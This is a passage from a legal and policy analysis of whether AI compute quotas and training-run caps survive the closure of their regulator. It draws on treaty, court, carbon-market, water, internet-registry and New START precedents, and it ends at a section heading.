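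South Africa could not loosen the terms by itself either. Any change had required the consent of the League's Council, and the Court gave that power to the General Assembly. By analogy, the holder of a compute quota could not raise its own limit after the regulator closed. If there were no successor, though, nobody could agree to a change in either direction, including the reductions that a training cap needs as algorithms improve. (Some courts and treaties deal with this through rollover rules, the subject of the next section.)

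A chip quota is only partly comparable to a colonial mandate. The Court stressed that the mandate was more than a contract and existed for the inhabitants and "humanity in general". Supporters of a worldwide cap on dangerous training runs could say the same of the cap. A quota that divides chips among rivals is closer to a bargain, in which each country accepts its limit in exchange for inspections of the others. A country that had lost those inspections could argue that it was no longer getting what it had been promised in return, and that it no longer made sense to treat the limit as separate from supervision. The Court also relied on the United Nations already existing and doing similar work, whereas no such body exists yet for compute.

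The opinion was only advisory, but the General Assembly accepted it that December, according to the International Court of Justice's later opinion on the territory, *Voting Procedure on Questions relating to Reports and Petitions* (1955). Ethiopia and Liberia later sued South Africa over its administration of the territory, and the Court dismissed their case in 1966. A disappointed Pakistani delegate at AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African states, said it did so because they had failed to establish a legal right or interest in the matter. In October 1966 the General Assembly terminated the mandate, and the Court upheld the termination in 1971. South Africa's duties under the mandate had lasted about twenty years after the League ended, but the two countries that tried to enforce them in court had failed.

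### A fine under an expired treaty

A duty is easier to enforce when the legal system around the old rules continues. The treaty of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, contained its own ban on cartels and expired on 23 July 2002. More than four years later, the European Commission fined a German steelmaker €3.168 million for breaking that ban. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the steelmaker's challenge in *ThyssenKrupp Nirosta (anciennement ThyssenKrupp Stainless) v Commission* (2011).

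The cartel dated from a meeting in Madrid in December 1993, where makers of stainless steel agreed to change the way they all calculated a surcharge for nickel and other alloying metals. The Commission first imposed fines in 1998, while the treaty was in force. ThyssenKrupp Nirosta had accepted liability for another company in the cartel, Thyssen Stahl, but the Commission had not given Nirosta a chance to comment on what Thyssen Stahl had done. The EU's courts therefore cancelled the part of Nirosta's fine that covered Thyssen Stahl's conduct, and the treaty had expired by the time the Commission tried to impose it again.

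ThyssenKrupp Nirosta cited Article 70 of the Vienna Convention and argued that no obligation or power could come from a treaty that had ended. It also pointed out that nobody had written transitional rules for cartels, although the member states had said they were ready to adopt whatever was needed. The Commission had based its power to fine on a general competition regulation, which covered breaches of the EC Treaty and did not mention the coal and steel treaty. The company therefore argued that the Commission had no legal basis for punishing it.

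The Court rejected the argument without discussing Article 70. It relied on a principle, which it traced back to Roman law, that the legal system continues when legislation changes unless the legislature indicates otherwise. The lack of transitional rules therefore counted against the company.

The Court then approved a fine that rested on two laws. The ban and the penalty came from the expired treaty, because that was the law when the steelmakers made their agreement. The Commission's power to impose the fine came from the newer regulation, because an authority needs a power in force when it acts.

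Continuity mattered here because the conduct was illegal throughout. The coal and steel treaty banned such cartels until it expired on 23 July 2002. Because that treaty had been a special exception to the general EC Treaty, the general treaty's almost identical ban applied to coal and steel from the next day. The Commission enforced both bans, and it had announced in June 2002 that it would keep applying the old rules to old infringements. The Court concluded that a careful company could never have counted on the change of treaty to let it escape penalties.

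The Court's ruling gives regulators only limited support. It allowed punishment for conduct before the treaty expired, which is close to what Article 70 preserves. Any duty on steelmakers after July 2002 came from the general treaty. A compute quota set under a broad export-control or competition law would have similar support if its own rule lapsed. If a stand-alone compute treaty expired, a prosecutor might have no current power to punish earlier breaches.

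There is also a time limit for punishing breaches. On the same day, the judges upheld a €10 million fine on ArcelorMittal Luxembourg for a steel-beam cartel that had ended in 1991. But its subsidiaries had already escaped the fine because the Commission had acted against them too late, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the Commission’s decisions fining ArcelorMittal Luxembourg* (2011). A laboratory that exceeded its quota just before the regulator closed could also escape a penalty if a successor took years to start work.

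### Savings clauses

A legislature can avoid this kind of litigation with a savings clause, a provision that keeps existing rules, permits and penalties in force when the law that authorized them ends or changes. The history of American export control, which later produced the chip quotas, shows what happens with and without one.

Congress let the Export Administration Act of 1979 expire in 1994, revived it briefly in 2000, let it lapse again in August 2001, and did not replace it until 2018. The export regulations stayed in force for almost all of this period. Each time the act lapsed, the president declared a national emergency under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and ordered the regulations to continue. An exporter in 1995 or 2010 still needed a licence from the same office, even though the act that had originally required it had expired.

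The act that replaced it, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has a savings clause that kept existing regulations, orders and licences in force until someone with authority under the new act changed them. Exporters did not have to reapply for licences they already held.

Exporters remained bound by their duties despite the lapses only because successive presidents wanted the controls to continue and renewed the emergency every year. In ThyssenKrupp's case, continuity was the default unless a legislature said otherwise, whereas the American controls needed a president to act. If a compute quota rested on an act with an expiry date, a president who disliked it could end it by doing nothing. After the country allocations of 2025, this is a plausible worry. When American radio licensing lost its legal basis in 1926, the government had no comparable stopgap.

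A savings clause for compute quotas should preserve the limit and transfer the old regulator's powers to a specific office. If a quota works through licences, holders cannot use it unless someone can issue those licences.

### What Ontario did with allowances that people had bought

Carbon markets offer better evidence than treaties on the separate question of whether a holder keeps its unused share. Ontario started its market in January 2017 and linked it to those of California and Québec a year later. The province issued a limited number of allowances, and large polluters had to hand in enough to cover their emissions. Traders could also buy allowances, including Koch Supply & Trading, a subsidiary of the American company Koch Industries.

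Koch spent $30,158,240.95 on allowances at a joint auction on 15 May 2018. *Koch Industries, Inc. and Koch Supply & Trading, LP v. Canada* (2024), the arbitrators' decision on Koch's later claim at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), describes what followed. On 7 June the Progressive Conservative party, which had promised to dismantle the market, won Ontario's election. The allowances reached Koch's Ontario account on 11 June, and Koch planned to move them to its California account, as it had after earlier auctions.

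On the morning of 15 June the incoming premier, Doug Ford, announced that Ontario would leave the market. That evening California and Québec blocked all transfers between Ontario accounts and their own. Koch tried to move its allowances on 18 June, but the system rejected the transfer.

Ontario had not yet changed any law, and Ford did not take office until 29 June. Koch still held valid Ontario allowances, but it had lost access to the two markets that would continue. A new regulation banned all dealing in allowances from 3 July.

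The Cap and Trade Cancellation Act followed in October. It did not compensate market participants, the category for traders like Koch, for their unused allowances. It also barred lawsuits against the government over the cancellation and prohibited the enforcement of foreign judgments about it. Koch applied for compensation anyway, and the province refused in March 2019.

Greenpeace Canada went to court because the government had cancelled the market without the public consultation that Ontario law required. In October 2019, two of the judges commented that the government had broken that law, but the court treated the case as moot because the Cancellation Act had already passed.

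Polluters were in a better position than Koch, because the duty to hand in allowances disappeared along with the allowances. The duty came back in another form when federal carbon pricing reached Ontario in 2019, and the province's own replacement scheme took effect in 2022, but the cancelled allowances were not restored. If a government abolished one compute quota system and built another, quota holders could likewise face limits again without getting credit for the share they had bought under the old system.

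### Why Koch lost

Because Ontario had closed its courts to the claim, Koch brought it under NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, which protected foreign investors. A new agreement had replaced NAFTA by the time Koch filed in December 2020. According to the Climate Litigation Database, Koch relied on the new agreement's provision for "legacy investments", which worked much like a savings clause and kept NAFTA's protections available for older investments. Koch could therefore still take its claim to a tribunal under the old treaty, but it had to show that it owned something the treaty protected.

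On 13 March 2024 the three arbitrators decided unanimously that NAFTA did not protect the allowances. The treaty protected property, and they looked to Ontario law to decide what counted as property. Their central finding, according to *NAFTA*, the Government of Canada's official summary of claims against the country, was that the allowances did not meet the definition of property in Ontario's common law.

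The dispute was largely about exclusive control. Canada argued that an owner must be able to keep everyone else out, including the government. Ontario's cap-and-trade act gave the government wide powers over allowances, stated that holders would receive no compensation, and did not call allowances property. Canada therefore described an allowance as a government-granted immunity from penalties for a certain amount of emissions, and said the government could take that immunity away.

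Koch replied that it had bought something valuable and tradable for business purposes, and that "property" has a broad meaning in international law. Koch's experts pointed to Canadian cases in which courts treated other government permissions as property. The tribunal also considered foreign decisions, including Armstrong, an English case in which the judge treated EU carbon allowances as a form of property. But it found that provisions in Ontario's act indicated a lack of exclusive control.

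NAFTA also protected some interests that came from committing capital to economic activity in a country. The tribunal found that neither the allowances nor Koch's trading business in Ontario qualified.

Kwan, Gao and Ma (2024), in *The Implications of Koch v. Canada for Emissions Trading Schemes*, put the claim at $31.3 million, slightly more than the purchase price. Koch recovered none of it. IISD's *ICSID tribunal rules that emission trading allowances do not constitute “protected” investments* notes that Koch could not contest the cancellation of its emission allowances because it had no protected investment. The tribunal never considered whether Ontario had treated the company fairly, so the award does not establish that governments may cancel allowances as they please. Its finding on property also depends on Ontario law, and an English court might have decided differently.

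Still, most compute quotas would probably resemble Ontario's allowances. Regulators normally keep the power to change or revoke a permission, which weakens a holder's claim that it is property. A legislature could declare quotas to be property, and holders would then have a much better claim to compensation if a later government cancelled them. But the regulator might also have to pay whenever it tightened a limit, which would be expensive for a training cap that has to keep coming down.

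### A company with 4,000 chips left to buy

Suppose a company pays $1,000 per chip at a government auction for a quota of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The regulator closes after the company has bought 6,000, leaving 4,000 of the quota unused, for which the company paid $4 million.

What the company may do depends on which laws remain.

| What has happened | The limit of 10,000 | The 4,000 still to buy |
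|---|---|---|
| The regulator has closed, but the treaty and the national law remain | still applies | available if the quota is a standing permission; out of reach if each purchase needs a licence |
| The treaty has ended, but the national law remains | still applies | as the national law provides |
| The national law has lapsed and nothing replaces it | no longer applies | the company needs no quota to buy them |
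| A new law has a savings clause and names a successor | still applies | available until the successor changes the quota |
| The legislature has cancelled all quotas but still bans purchases without one | no further purchases | lost, probably without compensation |

Under the reasoning of the International Court of Justice's 1950 opinion on South West Africa, closing the regulator alone would not end the quota system or free the company to buy 20,000 chips. The company's limit doesn't depend on the regulator's existence, and the company can hardly claim the right to buy 4,000 chips under a quota while denying the ceiling in the same document. A national court wouldn't have to follow an international opinion about a colonial mandate, but it would probably start from the text of the national law, which is still in force.

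Now suppose the company had already bought 12,000 chips before the closure, 2,000 over its quota. The excess remains a breach even if the treaty and the national law both end later. As in ThyssenKrupp's case, though, somebody would need a current power to punish the breach and would have to use it before the time limit ran out.

The $4 million is the hardest to recover. If the legislature cancels the quota, the company will have to show that local law treats it as property or promises compensation, and a clause that reserves the right to revoke quotas would greatly weaken its claim. If the law lapses, the company can buy all the chips it wants, but so can competitors who never paid for a quota.

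The company's best protection is therefore to use its quota while the regulator is still open. Koch had only four days between receiving its allowances and losing access to the California market. If a government announces a closure several months ahead, every holder has time and a good reason to buy the chips remaining under its quota.

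## The last agreed number

A compute limit can stay legally binding after its regulator closes, but nobody then has the power to change it. A rollover rule may keep the last agreed number in force, or the number may expire on a set date. An unchanged limit still gets stricter or looser in practice as chips and algorithms improve.

### Keeping the old number

In the 1990s Australia, Japan and New Zealand divided the catch of southern bluefin tuna, a valuable and badly depleted fish, through a joint commission in which each had a veto. After 1997 they could not agree on new quotas. Japan began an "experimental fishing programme" on top of its old quota, without the agreement of Australia and New Zealand. Those two countries started arbitration and, while the arbitrators were being chosen, asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg, for a temporary order.

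In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases*, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) issued an order on 27 August 1999 that restored the last quotas Australia, Japan and New Zealand had all agreed. Unless they agreed otherwise, Australia could catch no more than 5,265 tonnes a year, Japan 6,065 and New Zealand 420. The tribunal approved these limits by 18 votes to 4, and Japan's experimental catch in 1999 counted towards the limits. By 20 votes to 2, it also barred each country from experimental fishing unless the other two agreed or the catch came out of that country's own quota.

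The judges could use catch limits that every party had once accepted, so they did not have to work out how much tuna could be caught sustainably. A court asked to freeze compute quotas could likewise use the last agreed numbers without deciding how much compute is dangerous.

The order lasted less than a year. On 4 August 2000 the arbitrators decided, by four votes to one, that they had no jurisdiction. The dispute also fell under the three countries' 1993 fishing convention, which allowed arbitration only if every party consented. They therefore revoked the order, but warned the countries not to disregard the effects it had already had.

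A government that wants compute quotas to roll over should therefore write that rule into the treaty. A court can order a rollover only if it has jurisdiction, and a temporary order lapses when the case ends. The tuna commission was only deadlocked, so its members could still meet and agree on new quotas. The members of a dissolved compute regulator might be stuck with the old ones for much longer.

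### Letting the number expire

The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, which manages tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific, nearly lost its main conservation measures in December 2020. The measures, which included a seasonal closure for large net-fishing vessels, were due to expire at the end of the year. The commission decides by consensus, and its members finished their regular meeting without agreeing on an extension. They extended the measures through 2021 at an emergency meeting later that month. A dissolved regulator could not have called such a meeting.

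A larger set of rules is expiring on the Colorado River, which seven US states share with Mexico and several Native American tribes. The 1922 Colorado River Compact gives the four upper states a combined 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year, and the three lower states the same amount. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Since 2007, federal guidelines have set how the two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, are run and how much to cut deliveries when water levels are low.

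Sources give different dates for when the guidelines expired. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, gives 31 December 2025 in *Operating under the 2007 Interim Guidelines*. But the guidelines also governed the 2026 operating plan, so the bureau's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* gives the end of 2026. La Nación's *Lawsuit challenges new Colorado River rules* gives the end of September 2026, presumably because the new operating year began on 1 October.

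The fallback in the 2007 guidelines was to return to operating assumptions from a federal study of December 2000, in the first year of a drought that has now lasted 26 years. The older criteria had no objective rules for managing the reservoirs at low levels, which is one reason the government wrote the 2007 guidelines. This kind of fallback avoids a gap, but it can bring back rules that people had already found inadequate.

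Federal officials formally began work on a replacement in June 2023. The Secretary of the Interior brought the seven governors together several times, but the states did not reach an agreement. On 21 August 2026 the secretary adopted a framework without one, set out in the Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026). The framework runs to 2036, and the secretary will normally issue new guidelines under it every two years.

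The first set, the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), cuts the lower states' total from 7.5 million acre-feet to 6.25 million in both 2027 and 2028. Arizona would lose 760,000 acre-feet, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. The National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* puts these cuts at 27.1%, 10% and 16.7% of the states' normal allocations. If the three states do not sign the necessary agreements, the 6.25 million total still applies, but the secretary will divide it under existing law.

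Nevada sued on 24 August, and Arizona asked to join the case in October. The court expected the government's response by 10 December, according to Cowboy State Daily's *AG* (2026), and a Wyoming state lawyer thought that questions about the 1922 compact belonged in the Supreme Court. An environmental group filed another suit on 2 December.

The lower states have sent the government their own draft deal, still unfinished in early December, which would spread the cuts more evenly from 1 January 2027. KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026) reports that the river's largest user, the Imperial Irrigation District in California, is not part of the deal. Much or all of California's cut would therefore fall on the Metropolitan Water District, whose board has not approved the deal. Arizona's legislature also has to vote on it.

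Three years of talks and a known deadline did not produce a seven-state deal on the Colorado River, although the usual argument for an expiry date is that it forces people to negotiate. The three lower states have come closer to a deal, but in response to cuts the government was preparing to impose. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), a collection by academics and former water officials, describes the system of bargaining between the states as having collapsed and given way to the courts.

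Water still flows because the secretary has legal authority over the dams and can set a number when the states fail to agree on one. If a compute regulator were dissolved and nobody inherited its powers, no official could set a quota that way.

Drafters of an expiry clause also have to specify what rule applies once the number expires. A company whose quota has expired can buy no chips if the law bans purchases except under a quota, but it can buy as many as it likes if the quota was a limit on otherwise legal purchases. The Pacific tuna measures limited fishing that was otherwise legal, so their expiry would have left the fleet with fewer restrictions. The US country allocations for AI chips had no figures for the years after 2027, but they depended on a licence requirement that had no end date. Exporters would still have needed licences in 2028, but they would have had no allocation from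 which to judge when the Bureau of Industry and Security would start refusing applications.

### How a fixed chip quota tightens

A fixed quota can come to exceed the supply it divides, as happened with the Colorado compact. Its two shares of 7.5 million acre-feet total 15 million, and its drafters assumed an average inflow of 18 million, according to The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River's next 10 years*. The river's natural flow has averaged 10.3 million over the last seven years, the Colorado River Research Group reports. The unchanged shares have therefore gone from 83% of the expected water to 146% of the actual water.

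For chips, better hardware causes the change, because a faster chip uses up more of a TPP limit. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, converted the US country allocation of about 50,000 H100s into newer Nvidia chips. It also converted the exemption for small orders and the separate allocation for a data-centre company that had passed the Bureau's security checks.

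| Chip | Country allocation | Small-order exemption | Approved data-centre company |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 50,000 | 1,700 | 320,000 |
| B200 | 22,000 | 740 | 141,000 |
| GB300 | 13,200 | 450 | 84,400 |
| Typical chip of 2027 (estimate) | 6,400 | 220 | 40,800 |

The last row assumes that chip performance keeps doubling every 1.9 years, a trend Harithas takes from Epoch AI. He warns that the gains could be larger or smaller and come earlier or later.

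The fall in the number of chips makes the quota look harsher than it is. Measured by TPP, 13,200 GB300s have the same total processing speed as 50,000 H100s. A country under the quota falls behind only relative to countries without a limit, which can replace every old chip with a faster one and also buy more.

Better algorithms also help a country with a fixed chip quota. A country that ran 50,000 H100s in one cluster at half their top speed for three months could do a training run of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then two years later the same run would achieve what would have taken about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. The country could train a much more capable model than before, even though it would be further behind the leaders.

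Whether an unrevised chip quota still works therefore depends on its purpose. Harithas describes the aim of the US rule as keeping the middle group of countries at least a generation behind the frontier. A frozen TPP limit would have served that aim better every year, while becoming less effective at preventing anyone from training a dangerous model.

### How a fixed training cap loosens

Better chips do not tighten a cap on the size of a training run, because the cap limits the number of operations, not the speed of the machine. Better algorithms still loosen it. If developers need *g* times less compute each year to reach a given capability, then after *t* years a run at the cap achieves what would have taken a run *g*^*t* times larger when the cap was set.

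Take the 10^24 FLOP ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. At a threefold gain each year, a run at the limit after two years is worth:

10^24 × 3^2 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

At a sixfold gain, it is worth 10^24 × 6^2, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Estimates of the real rate vary a good deal. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a gain of about 2.8 times a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). The data ends in 2023, so the current rate could easily be outside that range.

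The table shows what a 10^24 FLOP run would be worth, in terms of the algorithms available when the cap was set.

| Years without revision | 1.8 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 |

At a threefold gain each year, this cap would take a little over six years to become as permissive as the loosest of the 2025 treaty proposals (10^27 FLOP) is today. At a sixfold gain each year, it would take less than four years.

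These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some new methods may help mainly with very large runs, which the cap forbids, and laboratories that cannot do large runs may discover fewer methods. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the cap is more than three times looser after two years.

### Rollover, expiry or a formula

Rollover is the easiest default to apply because holders already know the number, so nobody has to negotiate or calculate anything on the day the regulator closes. Rollover also stops a single country from ending every limit by refusing to agree to new ones.

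Over a longer period, though, rollover favors whoever benefits as the meaning of the number changes. Laboratories that want to train larger models would be happy to leave a training cap unchanged while algorithms improve, as would a country without a chip quota to leave its rivals' quotas unchanged. Either could block a revision by refusing to discuss it.

Expiry handles outdated numbers better, because it keeps holders from being stuck for decades with a limit that no office can correct. The Bureau of Industry and Security could reasonably leave the years after 2027 blank because it expected to still be there to fill them in. But for a cap on dangerous training runs, an expiry date gives anyone who wants no limit a date to wait for, and if the regulator is gone, they can be fairly sure nobody will renew the cap. Expiry makes sense only if a working body can set the next number or the parties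 would be content with no limit.

A formula changes the number without a new agreement. On the Colorado River, the upper states want reservoir operations to follow the river's actual supply. Tom Romero, a law professor quoted in ABC15's *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*, suggested replacing the fixed allocations with percentages of the available water. Each party's allocation would then shrink automatically in a drought. The parties would still have to agree on the percentages, and someone would have to measure the water.

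The US limit on H200 sales to China already follows a formula and rises with the exporter's American sales of the same chip. But once American customers have switched from H200s to newer chips, the limit will stay fixed at its last level.

For a training cap, the formula could follow a published index of algorithmic efficiency or a schedule written into the treaty. An index would be more accurate, but a trusted organisation would have to produce it, and laboratories keep many of their best methods secret. A schedule doesn't require such an organisation, because the parties could agree at the start to divide the cap by three every year, so that 10^24 FLOP becomes about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two.

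The schedule would be wrong to some extent, because nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve. If they improved sixfold each year and the schedule assumed threefold, the cap would be four times too loose after two years and 32 times too loose after five. A fixed cap would be 36 times too loose after two years and nearly 7,800 times too loose after five. If progress were slower than the schedule assumed, the cap would become stricter than the parties intended, and some might leave. Even so, a rough schedule is clearly better than a fixed number for a cap meant to prevent dangerous training. The parties could still replace the schedule whenever they agreed on something better.

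A falling cap is harder to enforce, however, because chips outside monitored facilities can reach it sooner. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty allows outside those facilities would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would need a little over five months to reach the cap in force two years into the schedule, and less than three weeks to reach the one in force after four years.

To keep the original four-year margin, the parties would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips at the same rate. The limit would fall below two H100s after two years and below one after three. A schedule can therefore replace a missing regulator for a few years at most, unless governments are prepared to monitor people who own a single chip.

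## Who keeps the register and counts the chips

Enforcing a compute quota requires both a register of how much compute each holder may have and a count of how much each holder actually has or uses. Neither is much use without the other. If a laboratory runs 12,000 H100s, for example, nobody can show that it exceeded its quota without proof of whether the quota was 10,000 or 15,000.

A regulator normally keeps the quota register and counts the chips, but one job can fail while the other continues. Africa's internet address registry spent years in disputes over who controlled its register, while anyone could still see which addresses were in use. By contrast, from 2023 to 2026 the United States and Russia both knew their nuclear limits exactly but could no longer inspect each other's missiles.

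### Africa's internet address registry

Networks on the internet need unique addresses. Five regional registries allocate these addresses and record who holds them. The African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC), a non-profit company in Mauritius, has done this for Africa and the Indian Ocean since 2005. Addresses in the older IPv4 format are scarce, so an allocation is worth money, as a compute quota would be.

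AFRINIC's worst troubles began with one large holder. Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company, received about 6.3 million IPv4 addresses in four blocks starting in 2013, according to *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*, an opinion piece on CircleID. AFRINIC tried to take them back in 2021, but the company obtained a court order that prevented it. More litigation followed, and by late 2022 AFRINIC had neither a working board nor a chief executive. In 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius appointed a receiver to run it on the court's behalf.

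The receiver's main task was to hold an election for a new board. The first attempt, in June 2025, collapsed after allegations that people had cast proxy votes for members without the members' knowledge (HeadTopics, *ICANN Joins Legal Action to Protect AFRINIC's Role*). The receiver reported the irregularities to the court, which gave AFRINIC until 30 September to try again. Members elected a board that month, and the seats listed by AFRINIC (2025) included seats for six African regions.

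The register survived all of this. In its statement on the election, the Number Resource Organization (NRO), which coordinates the five registries, credited AFRINIC's staff with keeping operations running for three years (NRO, 2025). Internet traffic also kept flowing, because networks do not need AFRINIC's permission to carry data to an address. They did need AFRINIC for new allocations and for an authoritative answer when two parties claimed the same block.

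AFRINIC's crisis has continued under its new board. In a joint statement, the directors and the receiver said the receiver would stay until the court discharged him, and he was still acting for the company more than a year later. Cloud Innovation has asked the court to wind AFRINIC up and appoint a liquidator, but the court has not decided. CircleID expects the case to return in February 2027. That date comes from an unnamed judge, and no published order confirms it. ITWeb's *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town* describes a public policy meeting that AFRINIC held there in November 2026.

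Part of the dispute is about AFRINIC's register of company members, which Mauritian law requires and which determines who can vote and appoint directors. It is separate from the address register, which shows who holds which addresses. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ordered AFRINIC to add Cloud Innovation to the members' register, and an entry appeared in the public company records in October 2026. The receiver demanded its removal (Nkosi, 2026, *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*). AFRINIC points to a later oral ruling that described Cloud Innovation as "simply a resource member", meaning that it holds addresses without the rights of a company member.

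A compute regulator that gave quota holders votes over its management could face the same fight. A laboratory with a large quota would have a strong reason to seek control of the body that records and limits its quota, or to have that body dissolved if it failed to win control.

AFRINIC's case also raises the question of whether a register ends when the company that maintains it is wound up. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates internet addresses worldwide, obtained permission in May 2026 to join the winding-up case. It wants to argue that the addresses are not AFRINIC's assets, so a liquidator cannot distribute them. A law that creates a compute regulator could avoid this argument by stating that the quotas and the register do not belong to the regulator.

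### Draft rules for a failing registry

ICP-2, the 2001 policy that governs the recognition of regional registries, sets ten criteria for admitting a new registry but has no procedure for removing one, as Domain Brief's *Erstmals soll geregelt werden, wie ein RIR seine Anerkennung verliert* points out. In late 2023 the NRO asked its address council, the ASO AC, to revise the policy. The council delivered the resulting *Governance Document for the Recognition, Operation, and Derecognition of Regional Internet Registries* in July 2026.

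Under the draft's first safeguard, each registry would have to regularly share its records, procedures and systems with an emergency operator, in enough detail for the operator to take over. Escrow or data-protection controls could apply to the copies.

The second is a way to bring in that operator. A registry that could no longer provide its services could call in the operator. ICANN and two-thirds of the other registries could also jointly do so without that registry's consent. With five registries, that means three of the other four. An earlier draft required unanimity. The arrangement would end after 90 days unless the same parties renewed it, and the registry could resume its work once it showed that it was able to.

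ICANN could withdraw recognition from a registry that seriously and persistently broke the rules. The registry would first get a chance to fix the problem under a rehabilitation plan, and two-thirds of the other registries would have to support its removal. The removed registry would then have to hand over its services to a named successor and do nothing to delay the transfer.

None of this appears to be in force yet. The NRO's *Process for the review of ICP-2 and Timeline*, last updated on 4 September 2026, schedules approval for the final quarter of the year but leaves the NRO's executive council and ICANN to work out the procedure.

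The emergency rules would also probably not have rescued AFRINIC. They apply when a registry cannot adequately provide its services, and AFRINIC's staff mostly kept its services running. If an emergency operator had served for all three years, ICANN and the other registries would have had to renew the arrangement twelve times. The draft's requirement for an elected board in effective control fits AFRINIC's problem better, but removing a registry for failing to meet it would be slow. A Mauritian court could presumably also block a handover, since the draft is not Mauritian law.

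The backup is the most useful of the three rules for a compute quota. Withdrawing recognition works only if the institutions around the failed one still function, and a handover requires the registry to cooperate when it has the least reason to. A copy made in advance depends on neither, but it has to be recent. A successor would have learned almost nothing about purchases from the US Bureau of Industry and Security's public dashboard of chip allocations, which the bureau apparently never updated after the first day.

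A copy also needs someone with the authority to declare it the official register. Without one, if two companies claimed the same quota of 5,000 chips, nobody could say which was in breach. Both could run that many chips without any technical problem, whereas the operators of two networks that use the same internet address will soon notice because some of their traffic will go to the wrong place.

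Governments might object to the copying itself. CircleID's *Implementation Challenges of RIR Emergency Operations Under the ICP-2 Framework* warns that moving members' data abroad could break data-localisation or privacy laws. A register of the chips in military or intelligence data centres would be far more sensitive than a list of internet addresses, so a regulator might have to publish only each country's quota and total, and leave the details in escrow.

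### New START without inspections

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, including those not deployed. These limits were public, so they didn't depend on a register that could be lost.

The two governments did the counting themselves, without an international agency. They exchanged detailed data every six months and notified each other when they moved a missile or changed its status. Each could also inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it.

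Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia stopped sending data and most notifications but promised to keep to the numerical limits until the treaty expired. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and began withholding its own data in response.

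Both countries could still use spy satellites to watch missile silos, submarine ports and bomber bases. Satellite images could give a good idea of how many missiles and bombers Russia had deployed, but not of how many warheads were inside a missile's nose cone.

Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, shows why this mattered. It listed 540 deployed missiles and bombers, 160 below the limit, and 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Russia would have had to deploy more than 160 additional missiles or bombers to exceed the first limit, and American satellites would very probably have noticed. But it could have exceeded the warhead limit by 49 by adding one warhead to each of 50 missiles that had room for it, and their silos and submarines would have looked the same as before.

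As a result, American officials lost confidence in the warhead count. The State Department said in a January 2025 report to Congress that it could not verify that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit in 2024. It judged that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered the previous September to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Trump had said this sounded like a good idea, but when the treaty ended he called for a new one instead of an extension. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said later in February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. That promise did not restore inspections. The treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites also ended, so satellite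 counting, the only method left, lost its legal protection.

New START suggests that outsiders can check a limit on large objects for some years after inspections end, if the holder is not already close to the limit. Compute quotas would be harder to check this way. The United States had decades of experience watching Russian missile bases and a detailed Russian declaration to start from. Even if satellite images reveal a data centre, they do not show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

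### How many chips outsiders can find

The Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite are the best available example of a chip count made without inspectors. Epoch AI traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, it attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

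Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose compared with the US country allocation of 2025, which was only about 50,000 H100s.

The chips' locations are much less certain. Epoch AI could place 15% of them, about three million, in known facilities. It relied on permits, company documents and satellite images, and a search that included smaller sites would find more.

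Ownership figures would be a decent start for checking a limit on how many chips each company may own. They are less helpful for a limit on use, because the owner of a chip often rents it to someone else. For example, a cloud provider might own 100,000 chips and rent 20,000 of them to a laboratory whose quota is 10,000. An outside researcher could trace every chip to the provider and still not notice that the laboratory had exceeded its quota.

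Ownership records also go out of date. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if officials track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. If the regulator closes and the tracking stops, every chip sold afterwards adds to the number that somebody would have to find.

### Why smaller limits are harder to check

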